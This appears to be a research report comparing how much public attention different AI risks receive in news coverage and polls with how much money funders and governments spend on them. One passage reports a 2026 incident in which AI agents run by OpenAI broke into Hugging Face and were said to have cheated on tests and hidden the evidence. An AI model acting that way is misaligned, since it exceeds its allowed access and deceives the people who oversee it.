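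News coverage of AI is hard to compare across countries, even among English-language outlets. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. But 41% of North American articles about other subjects were negative. The North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw cautionary lessons than those elsewhere, though adjusting for tone reduced the difference to 5 points. A high count of AI harms in American news may therefore reflect how American outlets cover news in general as much as it reflects AI. Comparing risks within the same country avoids most of this problem.

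Duplicate stories also complicate the count, because one news agency report can appear on dozens of sites. Neither of the two studies describes removing duplicates. Whether they should be removed depends on the purpose. Counting a story once makes sense for learning what editors think is important, but a measure of what the public sees should include every copy, preferably weighted by its number of readers.

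Neither study has data on readers, so a column that a few hundred people open counts as much as a story that millions read. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) says that people use their smartphones for four to five hours a day, and that news outlets compete with everything else on the phone for a share of that time. The Norwegian Refugee Council's index of displacement crises uses each article's potential audience, which would be an improvement, but this is normally the audience of the whole site and can't show which stories people skipped.

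Passing mentions may be the biggest source of error. Piper and Pearman began with 48,201 articles that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Only 8,924 were about AI, and some of the others were about Air India. They tested four ways of filtering the articles, including counting the mentions and checking the first five sentences. Asking a language model for an article's three main topics and checking whether AI was among them worked best, with an F1 of 0.85. Acisu's rule for causes of death, which requires more than one mention, is simpler but may be less accurate here.

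Risk words are no more reliable. Shen checked 20 leading articles for each of her 18 topics, and in some articles the AI words and the risk words referred to different subjects. For four topics, three or fewer of the 20 articles discussed a harm from AI in any depth.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* avoids this mistake because GPT-4o read the whole article and linked each harm to an AI system. But it gives one sentence about extinction in a long article on chip sales the same weight as an investigation into extinction risk. Shen's method weights topics better because it divides each article among them in proportion to its words, so an article mostly about jobs and partly about electricity would count mostly towards jobs. Nobody seems to have combined this weighting with a language model's more accurate reading.

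### Front pages, airtime, searches and posts

Other measures, such as counting only front-page newspaper stories, would avoid some of these problems. Front pages have room for only a few stories, so they show what editors consider most important, and large numbers of minor business articles wouldn't affect the count. But few stories about AI risks reach the front page, and dividing them among seven domains would leave very few in each.

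Television reaches people who never open a news site, and airtime measures prominence better than a count of items does. Sorting broadcasts used to take far too much labour. In February 2026, GDELT Project's *An experiment in deeply analyzing the trends themes of one week* (2026) used Google's Gemini to sort a week of news from 41 channels around the world by theme, with links back to the broadcasts. The experiment covered all subjects, not AI risks in particular, but researchers could use the same approach to measure each risk's airtime.

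Search data show what people look up, not what news outlets publish. Google Trends, the usual source, divides searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the result so that the highest point is 100, so it gives no absolute numbers. It is useful for showing when interest in one term rose, but much less useful for comparing risks, because the reason for a search is often unclear. Someone who searches for "AI jobs" may fear losing a job or want one in the industry, and someone who searches for "deepfake" may want to make one. Risks without a common name, such as an AI system pursuing its own goals, barely show up in the data.

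Social media posts come with counts of views and shares, which give a measure of how many people read them. However, a small minority of users write most of the posts, some accounts are automated, and the platforms have made data harder to get. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how different channels of public discourse present language models in health, but no similar comparison seems to exist for the full list of AI risks.

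Article counts are still the best choice for a comparison with spending because they are the only one of these measures published for all seven MIT domains. Search data could be a useful check on timing.

### Coverage since October 2024

Both studies by Allaham's team cover news only through October 2024, and coverage has changed a lot since then. Shen found that the proportion of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both AI and risk words rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Passing mentions inflate both figures, but they can hardly explain a 25-fold rise.

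The mix of risks has probably changed too. In Shen's data, the highest peaks for socioeconomic and environmental harms came in 2024 and 2025. They coincided with stories about data centres' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions and how few permanent jobs they create. The 1.86% figure for environmental risks is therefore probably well out of date.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also found that attention shifted between risks. It sorted these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some spiked occasionally and others declined.

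Two newer collections include articles from 2026, but neither can replace a count of articles by risk. *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) collects 1.1 million articles on generative AI to study how the news frames its governance. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring company CARMA, analyses 6,006 articles from 500 outlets published between January and June 2026. That is only about 12 articles per outlet, and the period ends just before the year's biggest AI safety story. The report describes a shift from AI as a "productivity tool" to "strategic infrastructure", and singles out military uses and a backlash among young people for closer study.

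In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the autumn, people carried out cyberattacks with the help of AI. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a count of coverage by risk for the months since the break-in. AI system safety and malicious use have very likely both gained coverage, but there is no good basis for saying how much.

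The break-in would also be hard to classify. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the agents had cheated on tests and tried to hide the evidence. A coder could put the story under AI system safety, because the agents misbehaved, or under malicious use, because it was a hack. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". It argues that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and that journalists too readily accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are. The article criticises the alarm about AI, but a model used to identify harms might well count it as a report of danger.

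A big event can also change the share of coverage that unrelated risks get. If American coverage of AI system safety doubled from its level in the 2022–2024 sample while all other coverage stayed the same, its share would rise from 13% to 23%. The share for socioeconomic harms would fall from 25% to 22%, even though the number of articles about them hadn't changed. Comparisons of coverage before and after July 2026 should therefore report the number of articles as well as the shares.

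Updating the count would be fairly simple, since GDELT is free and the search terms and prompts are public. A current model would probably sort the articles more accurately than GPT-4o did. It should also re-sort some of the 2022–2024 articles, because differences in how the two models sort could otherwise look like changes in news coverage.

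## Measuring how much each AI risk worries the public

Researchers need polls to find out whether readers are worried about a risk, because counts of news articles only show what editors publish. There are now many polls about AI, but the share of people who appear worried about the same risk can range from a small minority to a majority, depending on how the pollster asks about it.

In June 2025, 43% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. But when the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% chose AI.

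The two years between the polls explain little of the difference. Rethink Priorities mentions a YouGov poll from shortly before its own in which 46% were concerned, so concern was just as common in 2023. In August 2025, two months after the 43% result, YouGov asked people to pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. Only 16% picked AI, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), while 55% picked nuclear war.

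### What each kind of question measures

Most polls ask people to rate one risk at a time, for example from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned". Nobody has to choose between risks, so nearly everything scores highly. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study of 403 Americans who rated 16 AI risks in October 2025. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about every risk except the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored slightly higher than the others, most of which were too close together to rank with confidence. Participants read about each risk before rating it, which may have raised the scores.

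Ratings of "concern" are also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about extinction might mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. The group therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought this was at least moderately likely within 50 years. In YouGov's earlier poll, which set no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely.

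Pollsters can instead ask people to **choose from a list**, usually picking their top one or three risks. This measures how a risk compares with the others on the list, but not how worried anyone is, since a person who picks three risks may be nearly as afraid of a fourth. When the polling firm JL Partners used this format between December 2025 and February 2026, 37% of Americans put AI-enabled fraud in their top three, according to the press report *America's AI Fears Exposed*. In the same poll, 48% said that AI was having a negative impact on children, but only 14% ranked children's safety as their top concern.

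When Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September 2026 which of two risks was more concerning, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone asked only about the risk from autonomous agents might well have said they were very concerned about it.

**Open-ended questions** show which risks come to mind without a list to steer respondents, but someone has to sort the answers, and short ones are often ambiguous. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). That could mean either that a system escapes its developers, or that employers and governments leave too many decisions to software, which are separate entries on the MIT list. This format probably also favours risks with familiar names, such as job loss.

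Finally, pollsters can **rank AI against other problems**, such as inflation or crime. This comes closest to measuring how high a priority people give AI. Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026), for example, tracks the top concerns of people in 30 countries. These polls usually treat AI as a single issue, if they include it at all, so they don't show which AI risk people have in mind.

Only some of these formats suit a comparison with spending, which requires shares that add up to 100%. A pick-one question produces shares directly. A pick-three question requires dividing each risk's percentage by the sum of all the percentages. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the percentages for all the causes of extinction add up to 208%, so AI's 16% is about 8% of the choices. That is much closer to Rethink Priorities' 4% than the original 16% is.

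Ratings can also be converted to shares, but this makes the risks look more alike. In October 2026, Ipsos asked Americans about five AI risks for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The proportion who saw a "high risk" ranged from 73% for hacking to 33% for extinction. Dividing these by the sum of all five percentages gives shares of 25% and 11%. A respondent who considers all five a high risk adds equally to each, even if one worries that person far more than the rest. Because the shares are so even, most of the variation in the gaps between attention and spending would come from spending.

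### Results for 2026

The table below gives 2026 results for Americans, sorted by risk. It draws on two polls already mentioned, the one by JL Partners and the one for ABC News, and on four others:

- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two rounds of a survey by the University of Pennsylvania
- Gallup (2026), from a survey with Bentley University
- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)
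- YouGov's *AI* (2026)

| Risk | What respondents said | Result | Poll | Date and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | 79% | Gallup | May; 3,270 |
| Job loss | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% | Pew Research Center | June; 3,488 |
| Job loss | "High risk" of many jobs being eliminated | 65% | ABC News | October; 2,545 |
| Job loss | AI will decrease the total number of US jobs | 64% | YouGov | March–April; 1,099 |
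| Job loss | Negative impact over 10 years | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 |
| Inequality | "High risk" of greater economic inequality | 54% | ABC News | October; 2,545 |
| Hacking | "High risk" of AI hacking secure systems | 73% | ABC News | October; 2,545 |
| Fraud | Among top three concerns | 37% | JL Partners | December–February; over 3,000 |
| Privacy | Negative impact over 10 years | 69% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 |
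| Surveillance | Among top concerns | 28% | JL Partners | December–February; over 3,000 |
| Children's safety online | Negative impact over 10 years | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 |
| False information | Negative impact on accuracy of online news and information | 51% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 |
| False information | Inaccurate chatbots among top concerns | 32% | JL Partners | December–February; over 3,000 |
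| Dependence on AI | "High risk" of people losing the ability to decide without it | 62% | ABC News | October; 2,545 |
| Mental health | Negative impact over 10 years | 48% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March; 1,330 |
| Environment | Negative impact over 10 years | 48% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 |
| Extinction | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% | ABC News | October; 2,545 |

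The results in the table come from different types of question, so they can't be ranked against each other. Fraud's 37% comes from a top-three question and hacking's 73% from a rating, so the gap between them doesn't show that people worry less about fraud. The table also omits discrimination, one of the seven MIT domains.

The five results on job loss range from 58% to 79%. Much of that range is probably due to differences in the answer options. YouGov let respondents say they were not sure, and 18% did. Among the rest, 78% expected fewer jobs, almost the same share as in Gallup's poll. Annenberg let respondents say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 23% did.

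"Not sure" answers can also change the order of risks within a single survey. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center results, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, compared with 58% for jobs. But 30% had no opinion about China, and only 7% had none about jobs. Among people with an opinion, the shares are nearly equal, at 61% and 62%. A risk can therefore score low because many people haven't thought about it, rather than because they have and aren't worried.

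Annenberg asked about seven of its 13 areas only in the first round and six only in the second, and it warns against treating all 13 as one ranking. Some answers can change a lot in the four months between rounds. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. Individuals' answers about that overall effect were only moderately consistent, however, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would be a perfect match.

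People also worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. In YouGov's poll, 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs nationally. Among those in work, 41% expected fewer in their industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or salary cut. Annenberg found that kind of personal worry in 29% of its respondents, but 30% of them weren't working. Among those who were, about 41% were worried. Travis M. found the same pattern for AI in general, with 43% more concerned about society than about themselves and 2.4% more concerned about themselves.

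The societal figure seems the better choice for comparing public concern with spending, because for most risks, including extinction, a poll can't separate people's worry for themselves from their worry for society. A labour ministry planning retraining might care more about the personal figure, since workers who feel their own jobs are safe may not sign up.

### How the list changes the answer

When a poll asks people to choose from a list, the results depend on which options the pollster included. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. More than half of the respondents therefore chose an electricity problem. If the list had left out electricity, job loss might have come first. The report on the JL Partners poll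 gives no figure for job loss, so it may not have been an option, which could partly explain why fraud came top.

Asking people to choose from a list can reverse the differences between groups. In October 2026, according to ABC News, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans. But in YouGov's top-three question of August 2025, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of this reversal may be a real change in opinion over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at around 45%.

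The list of options probably affected the results too. It included climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when concern about AI was about equal in both parties. In that poll, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

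Offering a middle option also has a large effect. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent polls on general attitudes to AI. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The Ipsos poll for ABC News had no middle option, and 42% called AI good for society. All five polls found more negative views than positive ones despite their different wording, but the share of Americans reported as positive about AI could be 9% or 42%, depending on which poll is cited.

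The subject of the question can be just as important. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general instead of AI, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). That is slightly below the 43% who were concerned about AI alone in June 2025, even though "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. People evidently react to whatever the question brings to mind instead of adding up the dangers.

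### Who answers, and who pays for the poll

Roser includes only polls that recruited people at random, by calling random phone numbers or by inviting people, mostly by post, to join an online panel. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, are cheaper but less reliable. He cites an opt-in poll in which one in five American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. In Pew's randomly recruited panel, only 3% gave that answer to the same question.

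YouGov's polls use an opt-in panel, and Rethink Priorities and Travis M. recruited people through similar online services. The large percentages in these surveys are probably good enough for a rough comparison. YouGov's 64% for job loss, for example, is close to the results from randomly recruited panels. Small percentages are much less trustworthy, because careless or joking answers can make up most of them. In YouGov's extinction poll, 3% of respondents, and 6% of those under 30, chose a zombie apocalypse. Rethink Priorities reduced this problem by removing people who failed attention checks, but its 4% for AI is still best read as "very few".

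Even good polls differ in how they reach people. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) cautions that differences from its earlier results may reflect its move from telephone interviews to online forms. Quinnipiac still interviews by phone, which may explain a small part of why it found much more worry about extinction than Ipsos did.

Many polls also have a sponsor with something to gain. eWeek's *85% of Americans Fear AI-Powered Scams* (2025) reports a survey that the Harris Poll ran for Alloy, a company that sells fraud-prevention software. The respondents behind the 85% figure agreed that AI has made scams harder to detect, which is close to a statement of fact and doesn't show how much scams worry them. The advocacy group AIPI (2026) explains proposals and arguments to respondents before asking for their opinion. For example, it tells them that government tests of AI models would focus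 on national security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. This is a reasonable way to find out what people would think after a short briefing, but it is nearly useless for measuring how prominent the risk already was.

Sponsors can also report a number accurately but describe it misleadingly. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) states that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but the figure it reports is 46%. The campaign could have found a real majority by offering only two answers, as Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) did. In that survey, 64% of Australian respondents said that the risks outweigh the benefits.

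### Differences between countries

Most of the polls that distinguish between AI risks are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's poll, respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society. Respondents in Nigeria had the most positive, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Views on jobs also differ between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates. Some of the contrast may come from who answers. In another survey in the same report, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's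 population as a whole, but differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

Optimism and worry can also rise together. Across the 30 countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey, 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said that such products made them nervous, also slightly up. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year while excitement rose by two. To measure both trends, a survey has to ask about benefits and risks separately, rather than asking only about risk or only whether AI is good or bad.

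The American figures can therefore be compared with American spending, but using them to judge what European or Asian governments spend would be hard to defend.

### Concern without priority

People may tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about a risk and then never vote, pay or do anything about it. They can say this without giving anything up, whereas making the risk a priority means giving up something else, even if only another issue on the list.

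British polls from mid-2026 show the difference between asking people whether AI worries them and asking which issues matter most. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impacts and one in five expected it to create civil unrest. A month later, an Office for National Statistics survey (ONS, 2026) asked about the most important issues facing the country, and the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) came top. In the same survey, 38% thought AI brings more risks than benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal.

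That doesn't quite prove that Britons consider AI unimportant, because someone who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably answer "the economy". In the Safe AI Campaign's Australian survey, 68% rated AI as important, compared with 87% for privacy, 83% for employment and 80% for misinformation. AI could affect all three, so a question that lists AI as a separate issue may also underestimate how much people care about its effects.

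AI ranked much higher in Public First's survey. According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. But Public First asked about the next five years, while the ONS asked about the present. Many people probably regard AI as a serious problem that hasn't arrived yet. Politicians who face an election next year may pay more attention to the ONS result.

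Some polls use the word "priority" without asking respondents to choose between risks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want their government to make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI, and about as many say the same of keeping AI under human control. Respondents could give both the top rating, so this poll, too, rates each risk separately. The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to a trade-off when it asked about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86%, but most respondents would hardly notice slower development. A question about higher taxes or more expensive software would be a harder test of their support.

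Voting is an even harder test, and voters who care a lot about AI may have no good way to show it. In the poll that Labow describes, taken about six weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. We would therefore learn very little from an election result about how high a priority AI is for voters. Data centres may be a better test, because people can fight a particular building near their homes. Annenberg found that 44% strongly opposed new data centres in their area, though it didn't ask whether they had done anything about it.

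Priorities can also change faster than opinions. Staff at the magazine The Argument compare AI to abortion in the United States. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. The staff suspect that AI would also need a crisis to become a leading issue. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't seem to have been enough. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did.

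## Measuring the money spent on each AI risk

No one publishes a breakdown of spending by AI risk. The nearest thing is a list of spending by funder, which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, publishes in a bulletin last updated on 1 November 2026. The listed amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals leave out governments, AI companies and most of the foundations that work on jobs or discrimination. They also include money that may not concern AI and money that funders may never pay out.

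### The AI safety funders

The table below gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars, followed by a more cautious figure for 2026. The cautious column leaves out money that may belong to other causes or may already be counted in another row. It also replaces targets with amounts already raised, given or close to final, or with last year's figure if no better figure exists.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | 2026, cautious | Basis of the cautious figure |
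|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 798 | Leaves out possible biosecurity money and a conditional $52M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 | 2025 figure; it has taken down the page with its 2026 target |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 | 2025 figure; the target is "up to" $100M and covers other causes |
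| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | 60 | Raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 34 | Jaan Tallinn's part only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 40 | Leaves out Dustin Moskovitz's part |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 22 | Lower estimate, minus grants made through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2025 figure; no 2026 total published |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0 | May all be Coefficient's money |
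| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | 10 | 8 | Slowest schedule for a €50M pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 7 | Given by 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 1 | Leaves out money for existing applicants, mostly given through Lightcone Commons |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **1,200** | |

Some money may be counted twice, mainly because Moskovitz gives through several channels. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 he also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to give about $5 million in the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new service that recommends grants to donors. Coefficient may include these sums in its own total.

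Removing every overlap visible in the bulletin lowers the 2026 total by about $50 million, or less than 3%. Manifund's view that repeats don't change the overall picture therefore seems right for these cases. Most of the $650 million difference between the two 2026 columns comes from uncertain plans and from money that may go to other causes.

Some overlaps may not be visible, though. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. Longview also advises wealthy donors, so if a donor took advice from both organizations, each might count the same grant.

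The only overlap in 2025 with a published amount is the $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund. The 2025 total depends far more on which figure is used for Coefficient, and using the lowest one reduces the total to about $480 million.

The bulletin's table also omits some small funders. The Future of Life Institute made $7 million in grants in 2025, and the company Mercor announced a $5 million fund in September 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million more. Together, these amounts are smaller than the error in Coefficient's row.

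### One funder, several totals

Descriptions of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 differ on which risks it covers. When it advertised for staff in May, Coefficient Giving (2026) said it was allocating around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and its website describes the money the same way. But in the same month Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior grantmakers, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion for AI alone from Good Ventures, plus more from other donors. Manifund cites Muehlhauser's post but describes the $1 billion as money for "catastrophic risks".

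In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting organisations). It listed biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. The most likely explanation is that its plans grew and AI alone now accounts for over $1 billion. The cautious figure in the table subtracts the $150 million, in case this is the same $1 billion as in May.

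The public grants database doesn't match Coefficient's own figure for 2025. It lists $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for AI, which covers governance and policy as well as technical work. But Coefficient says it committed more than that, $351 million, to just three kinds of AI safety work that year. The database may omit some grants, or some of the fieldbuilding money may come from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund adds that fund's $85 million to reach $409 million, which probably includes some work that has little to do with AI. The second fund's total had been $97 million shortly before, and apparently fell because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

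The gap is much wider for 2026. At the last count, the database listed $287 million for the two funds together, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on preventing misalignment, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical lab. As a result, Coefficient's AI funding appears to fall in the database for 2026, although it actually roughly tripled.

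Large grants also cover several years. Redwood's is for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution is to give part of the rest to other researchers. Counting all of these sums in 2026 overstates what the recipients will spend that year, most of all when a funder is growing quickly. Coefficient's commitments to this work are set to rise from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026, so actual spending is probably well behind these commitments.

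A database could easily count some of Coefficient's spending on AI and biosecurity as spending on malaria. Coefficient sometimes buys shares in for-profit companies in these two fields, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient itself has no financial interest in the companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

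### From pledge to spending

Announcements use "committed", "granted" and "invested" almost interchangeably, but money passes through several stages:

1. A pledge is a promise of a total, often over several years and without named recipients.
2. A commitment reserves money for a particular programme or recipient, sometimes with conditions.
3. A grant is an approved award to a named recipient, which the funder may pay in instalments.
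4. Spending happens when the recipient pays for staff, computers and so on.

The amounts a funder announces, approves and pays out can differ widely. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million across all its programmes and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out only about $200 million. Much of this money is unrelated to AI risk, since curing diseases is one of the foundation's main programmes. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, model safety and AI's effects on young people. It hadn't published a list of recipients by November, so the $250 million in Manifund's table is a guess.

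Announced funding can also be reduced or never arrive. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it seems not to have provided the money, and it has removed the announcement from its website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lowered the total for its 2026 round by about $1.4 million after publishing it and publicly withdrew one recommendation.

Some pledges are in kind rather than in cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at NVIDIA's valuation, but the computing power may cost the company considerably less to provide.

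The largest sums under discussion are projections rather than pledges. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Coefficient's chief executive calculated that giving away 10% of these assets a year would come to about $40 billion annually. No one knows how much of that would go to AI risks, or to which ones.

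A comparison with news coverage should ideally use spending, because recipients spend money as they do the work. Few recipients publish their spending by project, so the best substitute is usually the amount of each approved grant divided by the number of years it covers.

### Foundations outside AI safety

The biggest announced sum for AI's effects on society comes from a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year plan whose priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. At $100 million a year, the coalition would have been the second-largest funder in Manifund's 2025 column, but it doesn't appear in the bulletin.

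Public announcements so far account for far less than the $500 million. Seven months after the launch, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported $8 million in grants from the coalition's shared fund and $10 million set aside for an open call. Grants that the ten foundations make from their own budgets also count towards the $500 million, but neither announcement gives their total. Some of that money might have gone to similar projects without the coalition.

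It is also hard to say how much of the $8 million reduces a risk. TechEquity received $500,000 to hold technology companies accountable for economic harms, which fits the socioeconomic domain on the MIT list fairly well. The AI Now Institute received the same amount for work on labour, climate and government. The largest award, $3 million, is for a programme to help communities have a say in how AI is built and used, starting in public libraries. It is hard to count that award as spending on job loss or misinformation.

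Spending on discrimination and children's safety is even harder to find. Neither is among the coalition's five priorities, although a $500,000 grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology mentions civil rights. The OpenAI Foundation includes young people in its resilience programme but gives no separate figure for them. Organisations that work on civil rights or child protection may spend a good deal on AI without budgeting for it separately, so the lack of a figure is weak evidence that little money goes to these risks.

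Coefficient also funds work on AI's effects outside its AI safety budget. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient funding call worth $10–30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The call covers benefits as well as risks, so only part of the money belongs in this comparison.

### Government budgets

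The UK's AI Security Institute has the clearest government budget. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year (about $78 million at $1.30 to the pound) for the following four years. DSIT warns that the figures are a guide and may not match what it spends. If the plan holds, the institute's budget will shrink after inflation while private funding for similar work grows quickly.

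The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the 2026 budget, which provide "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, describes the $10 million as CAISI's allocation, although it was a maximum.

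NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give a slightly different number in *NIST Budget Update*. They put CAISI's funding at $11 million and report a request to raise it to $28 million for fiscal 2027, which Congress would have to approve. CAISI also has goals other than reducing risks. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for promoting American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models.

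No budget figure seems to be available for the European Union's AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that more than 40 people work in the office's safety unit, which shows that it spends some money on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected budget and staffing inadequate for the rules it has to enforce.

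Research councils could matter more than any of these bodies. UKRI, which distributes most of Britain's public research money, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Its strategy includes explainable AI, which might help with several risks, alongside faster computing and better public services. If 15% of the money went to reducing risks, it would equal the AI Security Institute's whole budget. UKRI's announcement doesn't break the money down by risk, so the actual share could be well above or below 15%.

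### Companies and private security

AI companies pay for a lot of safety work themselves, but they rarely publish what it costs. Anthropic has come closest to doing so. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

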